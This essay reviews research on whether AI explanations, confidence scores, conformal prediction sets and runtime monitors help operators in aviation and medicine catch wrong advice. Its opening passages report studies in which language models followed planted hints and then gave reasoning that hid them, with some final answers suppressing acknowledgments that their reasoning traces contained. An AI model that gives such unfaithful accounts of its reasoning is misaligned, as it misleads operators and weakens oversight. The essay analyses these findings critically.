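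Planting a hint is a better test, because the researchers then know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that one wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so in about half the cases. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a mistaken diagnosis in the notes from a previous visit. A model could adopt it and then list clinical reasons, as if it had reached the diagnosis independently.

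*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose parameters are public, using six kinds of hints, such as that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and its written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size did not predict it well. Among the hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. These figures also depend on how the reasoning is classified, and a second classification method put the overall rate at 82.6%.

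Operators should probably worry most about the difference Young found between the models' reasoning traces and their final answers. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. Final answers may simply be short and leave most things out, but the effect is the same for a reader who sees only the final answer, as a pilot with smoke in the cabin would.

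*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair point about omissions in general. A captain may divert partly because the first officer suggested it and still be truthful in giving the crosswind as a reason. But the objection is much less reassuring when a planted hint overrides an answer that would have been right, because the operator then needs to know about the hint.

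Reading a model's reasoning carefully does not reliably show which steps led to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models solving maths problems. The researchers restarted the model 50 times from each step in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, two steps looked nearly identical, each noting a possible error and proposing a check. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Larger language models that read the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum the data allowed. Models trained specifically for this task did far better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but remained weak on correct ones.

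Du and colleagues use a specific measure, under which a logically necessary step can be scored as contributing nothing if the model would almost certainly have reached the same answer without it. Even so, their result is a problem for any scheme in which experts approve explanations by reading them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly concludes that, in medicine, an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so only an intervention can test its faithfulness.

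Written reasoning seems to affect a model's answer more when the task is hard. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes that difficulty influences whether the text affects the answer. Du and colleagues likewise found fewer influential steps on easier problems, where the model often already favored its final answer before it wrote anything. If this holds for operational advice, the reasons shown with routine recommendations would be the least informative. Operators who judge a system by those reasons may misjudge how it will behave in a difficult case.

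### A cockpit assistant that promises traceable reasoning

FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit decision aid from Kairós Aeroespacial, shows why this matters in aviation. It is named after a method that crews already use, with steps for facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. According to AVweb, the product was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 entries in the competition at EASA's AI Days conference, held in Cologne on 9 and 10 September 2026.

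Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016) studied the method and describe a flight on which a structured approach might have helped. In July 2000 the landing gear of a Hapag-Lloyd airliner would not retract after take-off from Crete. The extended gear greatly increased fuel consumption, but the crew kept to their plan to reach Vienna and passed other airports on the way, until the plane ran out of fuel and its engines stopped.

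Kairós Aeroespacial promises "consistent, auditable decisions" in *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, a brochure for partners and investors, and reports validating the product in an Airbus A350 simulator. A log of the facts and options at each step would be valuable by itself. On the Hapag-Lloyd flight, it could have shown the falling fuel figure beside a list of the airports still within reach.

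Whether the listed risks actually determine the software's preference depends on what kind of AI the product uses, which the brochure does not specify. If fixed rules compare the options, the log could be as faithful as a decision tree. But if a learned model ranks the airports and a language model then writes the text under "risks", the entries under all six headings could be rationalisations. The brochure reports no test that would distinguish a faithful explanation from a rationalisation.

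Kairós could run such a test in its simulator. If the software gives the crosswind as its reason for rejecting an airport, the testers could repeat the scenario with no wind, and then with the wind restored and some unmentioned fact changed. If the recommendation stayed the same the first time and changed the second, that would suggest the stated reason was not the real one. The testers would need to repeat this over many scenarios and also remove facts in combination, because of the overlap problem in the medical studies. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes making the correctness of explanations part of the definition of an explainable system. Under that definition, a traceable log would not be enough without evidence from tests like these.

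### Should operators get explanations at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasons that no explanation of an opaque model can be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the operator doesn't know which those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief, shared by Schnurr, that interpretable models are typically less accurate. She finds little difference when the data consist of well-organised, meaningful quantities.

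The usual reply to Rudin is that much of the data in safety-critical work is of a different kind. Opaque models have their clearest advantage with camera images, radar returns and speech. A good readable model can also take more expert effort to build. Rudin's argument is still strong for the diversion assistant, because runway length, wind and fuel are the kind of data she has in mind. A manufacturer that prefers an opaque model for this job should have to show how much accuracy a readable one would lose.

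In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that the demand for explanations is often misplaced. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to do so because they had good evidence of its effects. London calls instead for careful testing of how accurately and reliably a system performs a defined task. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar position in 2021 after examining explanation methods in health care. They think current methods are unlikely to justify an individual decision to a doctor or patient, and they recommend thorough validation instead, although they accept that the methods can help developers find faults.

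Most of the experiments above support their scepticism about explanations. But validation, the alternative, describes how a system performs across many cases, and the operator has to decide about one. Nobody can validate a diversion assistant on hundreds of real cabin fires, and conditions in service may come to differ from those in the tests. London's defenders can answer that a misleading explanation doesn't help with the single case either, and that a confidence score or a warning about unfamiliar conditions might. That seems right, but a faithful explanation would reveal that the assistant had relied on an outdated runway closure notice, and neither the score nor the warning would.

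A more pragmatic position is to accept imperfect explanations if they help people make better decisions. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring the model even if it doesn't exactly match the computation. Fok and Weld's argument that verification matters more than faithfulness also supports this view.

This works best when the operator can check the stated fact and that fact is enough to settle the decision. It is riskier when people use the explanation to predict what the system will do next. A crew wrongly told that the crosswind was the reason for the system's output might burn ten minutes of fuel waiting for the wind to drop. A manufacturer that defends an unfaithful explanation as useful would have to weigh such cases against those in which the explanation helped.

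## How can a system tell its operator that it may be wrong?

A crew can judge a proposed diversion without knowing the reasons for it if they know how often such proposals are wrong. The diversion assistant could accurately show why it rejected an airport and still be wrong in a third of such cases. It could also be right 99% of the time without showing any reasons.

A system's reliability is also easier to check than a reason given for an output, because anyone with enough records can count how often outputs were right without looking inside the model.

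### Confidence scores and calibration

Suppose a camera system that helps pilots land has to identify the surface ahead of the aircraft. For each image, its neural network gives every possible answer (left runway, right runway, taxiway) a number between 0 and 1, and the largest number serves as the confidence score. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) points out that modern neural networks do not produce calibrated scores by themselves. Unless someone has checked, we therefore can't assume that 95% of the outputs with a score of 0.95 are right.

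A score is calibrated if, among all outputs with confidence p, the share that are right is also p. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate it by sorting outputs into 15 equal-width bins according to their confidence:

ECE = Σ (|S_b| / N) × |acc(S_b) − conf(S_b)|

The sum runs over the bins. S_b is the set of outputs in bin b, |S_b| is the number of outputs in that set, and N is the total number of outputs. acc(S_b) is the share of outputs in the bin that are right, and conf(S_b) is their average confidence. If one bin has 600 outputs with an average confidence of 95% and 90% of them are right, and the other has 400 outputs with an average confidence of 70% and 75% of them are right, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

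Developers can often reduce this error by fitting a correction to cases whose answers they know. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, cut the ECE of a rain forecasting model from 0.089 to 0.008 this way. The correction greatly improved the model's confidence scores but hardly changed its accuracy, which stayed close to 80%.

Even perfect calibration is only an average, so it can hide bad conditions just as the dispatcher's overall error rate hid the heatwaves. Imagine that the landing system produces 1,000 outputs with 95% confidence:

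| Conditions | Outputs | Right | Share right | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorms | 50 | 30 | 60% | 95% |
| Everything else | 950 | 920 | 96.8% | 95% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 95% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) over all 1,000 outputs is zero, yet in thunderstorms the system shows the pilot 95% confidence when it is right only 60% of the time. Storms account for 5% of the outputs and 40% of the errors. The ECE for the storm cases alone is 0.35, but the provider could discover this only if it recorded the weather in each test and included enough storms.

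A calibrated score can also be useless for picking out errors. A system that is right 95% of the time could display "95%" for every output and have an ECE of zero. For this reason, and because ECE depends on the choice of bins, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats it only as a secondary measure. The pilot needs scores that are high when the system is right and low when it is wrong, a property that *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity.

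### When conditions change

Calibration carries over to new cases only if they resemble the ones the developer used to check it. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs. On clean images, the models averaged 84% accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) just under 0.04. The researchers then added simulated cloud at five levels of severity. At the third level, average accuracy fell to 34% and all but one model had an ECE above 0.2. At the fifth, average accuracy was 15%. Almost every model became overconfident. Sensor noise did even more damage than cloud, and motion blur did much less.

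The usual corrections did not solve the problem. One correction, which rescales all the scores and was fitted on clean images, left the error under cloud essentially unchanged. Another roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The models that were best calibrated on clean images were generally not the best calibrated under cloud, so a buyer could not have used the clean results to choose between them. A runway camera is a different system and might do better, but its provider would have to show this with images of bad weather.

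Language models have similar difficulties. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) used one set of problems to set a maximum error rate for several small models, then tested them on a harder set. Two of the models had error rates several times the maximum. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a training method that improves calibration on unfamiliar questions, but concludes that the problem remains challenging. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) estimated when a video model had seen enough to answer. The ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on familiar material and 0.81 on an outside benchmark.

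Recalibration can help if someone has labelled examples from the new conditions. In *Pause and Reflect*, 25 such examples from the harder set brought the error rate back under control, although the models then answered fewer questions. For the landing system, 25 images from real thunderstorms seem obtainable, since the crew knows afterwards which runway each image shows. Recalibrating the diversion assistant is harder because nobody learns whether an airport the crew did not choose would have been better.

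### Sets that contain the right answer

Instead of one answer and a score, a system can display every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate fixed in advance. For the landing system, with a permitted error rate of 10%, it works like this:

1. The developer collects 99 images with known answers that played no part in training.
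2. For each image, the developer subtracts the model's number for the right answer from 1. If the model gave the right runway 0.7, the result is 0.3.
3. The developer ranks the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In flight, the system displays every answer to which the model gives at least 0.2 (that is, 1 − 0.8).

If the model gives the left runway a score of 0.70, the right runway 0.25 and the taxiway 0.05, the system shows the pilot both runways. With a clearer image, it might show only one.

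The guarantee is that P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, where y is the right answer, C(x) is the set displayed for image x, and α is the permitted error rate. It holds for any model, though a poor one will need larger sets. It assumes only that the new images are exchangeable with the 99, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A season of unusual storms would violate this assumption.

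The guarantee is again an average, so sets that contain the right runway 90% of the time could do so far less often in thunderstorms. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the rate may not hold for the cases that receive large sets. The guarantee may also cover fewer cases than a reader assumes. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) used the method to enlarge the boxes that a vision system draws around signals. The share of boxes that enclosed the whole signal rose from 11% to 92%, against a target of 90%, but these figures exclude signals that the system failed to detect, which the method did not recover. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), which has Airbus co-authors, applies the same technique to runways, and its results call for the same caution.

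Prediction sets seem to help people. Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 450 people labelled images, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but participants with conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks, though not consistently faster. In two of the tasks, the model's first choice was still more accurate than the participants who saw its suggestions.

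*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) found that prediction sets had an advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. On easy images, the sets were no better than a single answer, and sometimes worse. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises the more basic problem that the link between the guarantee and what a decision maker wants is unclear. For example, a pilot has to land on one runway, so a display showing two is useful only if she has time to look out of the window or abandon the approach.

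### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A separate program can check whether the system is working in conditions it was built for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three such monitors on a runway detector. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the declared limits of the operational design domain. The second, an out-of-distribution monitor, compared properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual activity inside the model after it had processed the image.

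The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images, judged by a strict standard for locating the runway. Together, the monitors rejected about half of those errors, but they also rejected correct detections on 31.1% of all images. They accepted 59.2% of the images, and the errors they missed made up 10.5% of the original total. A pilot who saw only the accepted detections would have faced an error rate of nearly 18%, only slightly below the 20.2% without monitors. The research team concludes that monitors of this kind still reject too much for safety-critical use. When the team added severe blur or noise to the images, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, which may be the right response to a camera in that state.

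An ODD monitor guarantees only that the conditions it measures are within the declared limits. The domain in this experiment required clear daylight, but the data included no weather information, so the monitor could not check that requirement. Even a perfect ODD monitor would not detect errors the system makes inside the domain.

"Inside the domain" may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody may have tested that particular combination of conditions. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a way to measure this coverage and try it on a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. They divided variables such as relative altitude and time to closest approach into small ranges, then removed combinations that could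 not lead to a conflict, which left 76,416. Their existing simulation data, with 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of these combinations (2.62%).

The figure is low partly because the team had not designed those simulations for coverage, but it still shows that a large amount of test data can leave most of a domain untested. The method also lists the gaps to fill. Even full coverage would not prove safety, because a combination counts as covered after one test, whether or not the system gave good advice in it.

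### Why most alarms can be false

A much better monitor than those in the runway experiment could still produce mostly false alarms. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of out-of-domain inputs and give a false alarm on 1% of the rest, in a system where one input in 1,000 is out of domain. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 would be out of domain, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also give false alarms on 999 of the other 99,900. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 would be true, or about 9%.

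Catching every out-of-domain input would barely change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about half. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of cockpit traffic displays, reports that designers typically set thresholds low, which allows more false alarms, because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

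A false-alarm rate per input also doesn't show how often an operator will be interrupted, so the operator's employer should ask for false alarms per hour or per shift. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which tested a warning system for hidden road hazards, a 1% false-alarm limit produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. That estimate is very rough because it rests on about six minutes of recordings.

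Hospitals have long experience with excessive alarms. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per intensive-care patient per day, more than 80% of which require no action. Staff become desensitised and respond late or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes the most dangerous form as an unconscious assumption that any given alarm is probably harmless. Training can help somewhat. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, response times fell by about 15% to 23% among nurses who received the reminder, but such reminders do not change the alarms themselves.

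In air traffic control, the *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025), written for the FAA, cites an estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route airspace needed no intervention. Many were correct but redundant because the controller had already acted. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a system in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts were false, mostly because the software treated two position reports from one aircraft as two aircraft. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 27% said they suppressed the alerts, and 73% said the false alerts increased their workload.

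Wickens and colleagues found no such effect in the American controllers they studied, perhaps because the controllers had their own view of the traffic. A pilot who gets a warning that the landing system has left its tested range has no comparable way to check it, so the hospital evidence may be more relevant. False alarms can also reduce trust in other equipment. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite experiments in which errors in one signal led operators to lose trust in seven others that worked perfectly.

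### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

Showing operators an AI system's confidence affects how they feel about a decision more reliably than it improves the decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI system's certainty was high. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the system.

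Nizri and colleagues asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast, and ran a similar experiment on loans. Adjusting the displayed probabilities for the way people misjudge them brought decisions closer to the predictions, which calibration alone did not do. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the adjusted system shows 90% when the true figure is 80%.

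That would be hard to defend in a cockpit, because the displayed number would be false and a pilot who compared it with results would discover this. Also, following predictions more closely is an improvement only when the predictions are reliable. Nizri and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. One found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions, partly because people need knowledge that the model lacks. Another found that exaggerated confidence made people more accurate.

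Experts can also follow wrong outputs when they see an uncertainty score. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The study attributes this to over-reliance, but it deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the score was misleading. With five people and no comparison group, it cannot determine how much of the agreement came from the experts' own mistakes and how much from misleading scores.

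### A number, a category or nothing

A numerical probability gives an operator the most information. An 80% chance of being right is far too low for identifying the runway to land on, but high enough for trying a shorter route to save fuel. But numbers take time to interpret, and they are less precise than they look when conditions change.

Categories such as "high" and "low" are quicker to read, and crews can learn a response to each. But what a category means depends on where the designer sets the boundaries. If "high" starts at 90%, outputs at 89% and 91% look very different, while outputs at 91% and 99.9% look the same. Operators should at least learn the boundaries in training, along with how often outputs in each category have been right.

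The third option is to show nothing until confidence crosses a threshold. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for this in medicine. Doctors have to verify every suggestion and may be misled by bad ones, so fewer and better suggestions would save them work. Some air traffic systems already do something similar, such as the conflict probe in American en route centres, which delays its alert until the prediction reaches a defined level of certainty.

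Withholding doubtful answers has two drawbacks. An operator may not be able to tell whether the system found nothing, withheld an answer or stopped working, so the display should mark withheld advice. A confidence threshold also depends on reliable scores. In the satellite experiment, almost all predictions under the heaviest cloud passed the threshold, although only 15% were right.

For the landing system, showing a category with the number available on request seems the best default, because pilots on approach have little time to weigh percentages. Outside the tested conditions, the system should replace the score with the reason for its absence, such as "not tested in thunderstorms", because even a low score would imply that someone had measured the system's accuracy in those conditions. The crew would also need a procedure for responding to that message, as EASA's objective EXP-18 requires,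 and the message would have to be rare enough that they keep taking it seriously.

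## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice and keep right advice?

Explanations often lead people to follow right advice more, but experiments seldom find that they help people reject wrong advice. Overall accuracy can rise even when people accept more wrong advice. If an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, people who accept 70% of its answers at random make 62 correct decisions, 56 by following right answers and 6 by rejecting wrong ones. If explanations lead them to accept 80%, still at random, they make 68 correct decisions, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and now accept 16 wrong answers instead of 14.

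The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues came close to this pattern. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The best group, which saw the most information, judged only 66.9% of the prices correctly, but would have reached 75% by accepting all of the system's advice.

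A large part of the reason for keeping a person in charge of safety-critical work is to catch wrong advice, so the cases where the advice is wrong matter most. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether explanations help operators catch those errors.

### The average benefit is small

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pools 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with explanations outscored people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' scores vary), but outscored people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09. In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct answer in 100.

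Even this may overstate the benefit. In the 17 studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the added benefit of explanations was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the four with a high risk, it was 0.28. Lists of influential inputs did slightly better than examples of similar cases, and counterfactuals did not help at all, but these differences between types of explanation could be due to chance.

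Because the meta-analysis counts correct decisions, it doesn't show whether people rejected more wrong advice. Its average also combines some very different results, so explanations may help a lot in a few settings and do harm in others.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance with explainable AI, and four found no change. But most of the 34 compared clinicians' performance before and after they received AI help, or measured how much they agreed with it, so the improvement may come from the advice rather than the explanation. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that also displayed heat maps. The study had no group that saw the same predictions without heat maps, so it can't show how much the heat maps contributed.

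### Clinicians and language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did include such a group in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, with its mistakes left in. The advice came in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

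The radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the single diagnosis. The research team concludes that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's errors. Its figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 only partly support this:

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
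|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who had read its reasoning followed it about as often as those who had seen little more than the diagnosis (30.4% against 30.6%). They resisted errors much better than radiologists given a ranked list of five options, but that is because the list group did so badly. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five options made radiologists feel nothing was missing.

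The reasoning group also had better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning group still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this. The advantage was no longer significant in another analysis, which kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, but this also removed cases in which the advice could have made the most difference. The most worrying result is in the second column of the table. Radiologists followed a right diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning behind it was faulty as when it was sound, which suggests they were not checking the reasoning closely.

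*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain among dermatologists. Seventy-six dermatologists classified 16 images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, first with an AI prediction alone and later with an added explanation that named the telling features and marked where they were. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is less than half an image per person. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the same images both times, always with the explanation second, so practice may account for some of the gain, though the researchers think doctors remember such images poorly.

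The same problem arises when doctors get general medical advice from chatbots, which they can consult as much or as little as they like. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. Using the advice was optional, but according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

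The trial didn't vary the explanations, so it shows the harm that wrong advice can do but not whether explanations reduce it. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors were told how accurate the model was on a standard test, and saw a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This is one of the better results for any remedy tested on professionals, and it came from information about reliability rather than explanations. The remedy depends on the three models detecting ChatGPT's errors, which they may do less well when the errors arise naturally and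 all the models share them.

### How the doubts arose

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula and its weights, and others saw only its result. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting its output. But when the formula badly mispriced an unusual apartment, participants who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting the error. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

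In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, which gives each the best chance of correcting the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Working with the system improved their results, but adding explanations to a confidence score improved them no further. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, the explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

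In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure along with predictions from an AI model, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased, for example against patients with a certain characteristic. Biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when clinicians saw no explanation, and by 9.1 points when heat maps on the chest X-rays showed what the model had relied on. The heat maps therefore failed to prevent most of the harm, and the small difference could be chance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop as part of its evidence that explanations can be counterproductive, but this goes too far because accuracy did not fall further with explanations than without them.

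In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding explanations did not significantly change this. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the system at the task, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. That is a problem for employers, who usually buy such a system because they expect it to outperform their staff at something.

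### Why reasons persuade

One proposed mechanism is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without examining what it says. This habit is sensible with people, since a person who gives reasons usually knows something about the subject, but it works badly with software that produces equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. The radiologists who followed correct diagnoses despite faulty reasoning fit this account. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also fits it. In that study, written explanations misled people with no experience of AI in 73.3% of the relevant cases, against 36.9% for people who had used AI before. But bar charts misled the experienced group in 59.0% of cases, so experience did not protect people from being misled in general.

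Explanations can also direct attention. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that by condensing the evidence into a few simple points, explanations encourage people to look for evidence that agrees with the model's conclusion. If a chatbot explains that a patient's fever and cough suggest pneumonia, the doctor checks for fever and cough and finds both. Every stated fact is true, but the explanation omitted the swollen leg that points to a blood clot in the lung, and the doctor didn't check for it. Time pressure makes this worse, because a hurried person is likely to stay with the model's description of the problem.

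Explanations can also give people too much information, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team blamed for the missed errors in apartment prices. With explanations, dermatologists in the melanoma experiment rested their eyes on an average of 16.7 points on the screen instead of 14.2 when they agreed with the system, and 22.7 instead of 19.6 when they disagreed. Chanda and colleagues think an earlier version of their system may have confused dermatologists by showing every explanation it generated, including doubtful ones. The newer version showed only the one with the highest confidence.

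What the user already knows probably matters as much as anything on the screen. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, who gave explanations, some of them written by a language model, to lay people and primary care doctors. The lay people showed more automation bias, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists. The 27 radiologists in the study rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the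 figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

### When checking is quicker than starting again

The most promising account of when explanations help is based on the effort of checking advice. A person who receives advice can accept it, work out the answer independently, or use the explanation to check it. Accepting always takes the least effort. Checking becomes attractive only if it takes clearly less effort than solving the problem from scratch and if being wrong has bad consequences for the person.

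Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. An AI system named the exit that a path led to, and some explanations drew the path. People can check whether a drawn path crosses a wall much faster than they can solve a hard maze. These explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes. They made little difference in easy ones, which people could solve anyway, and explanations that were themselves hard to follow did not help. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations are useful insofar as they let people verify an answer. Participants in the maze studies also relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake.

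The account fits several of the other experiments. A paragraph about a used car can't prove that the price is fair, so a reader who doubts it has to research the market. Explanations in that setting did not help people reject wrong advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. Readers can quickly notice a contradiction, and they can check an answer against its sources. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a system as its outputs become harder to corroborate.

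The clinician experiments fit less well. Step-by-step reasoning about a scan names findings that a radiologist can look for in seconds, yet it led to no more rejections of wrong diagnoses than the answer alone. Perhaps it saved no effort, because radiologists examine the whole scan anyway. Or the findings may have been present and only the conclusion wrong, in which case checking them would have reinforced the mistake. The biased heat maps fit even less well. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of an X-ray is about as quick to check as an explanation can be, but most clinicians did not draw the right conclusion from it.

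Explanations therefore seem to need to be easy to check, but that isn't enough. The person must also be able to recognise a failed check, and the fact being checked must settle whether the advice is right. In the maze, anyone can see that a line through a wall is wrong. On the X-ray, a clinician has to know that a heat map in the wrong place casts doubt on the prediction, and many have never learned this. The account could also be stretched to fit any result, since a sceptic can always say that a failed explanation was too hard to check. None of the clinician experiments above measured both how long doctors took to check an explanation and how long they would have needed without the advice. Until one does, ease of checking is a good guide for designers but not an established law.

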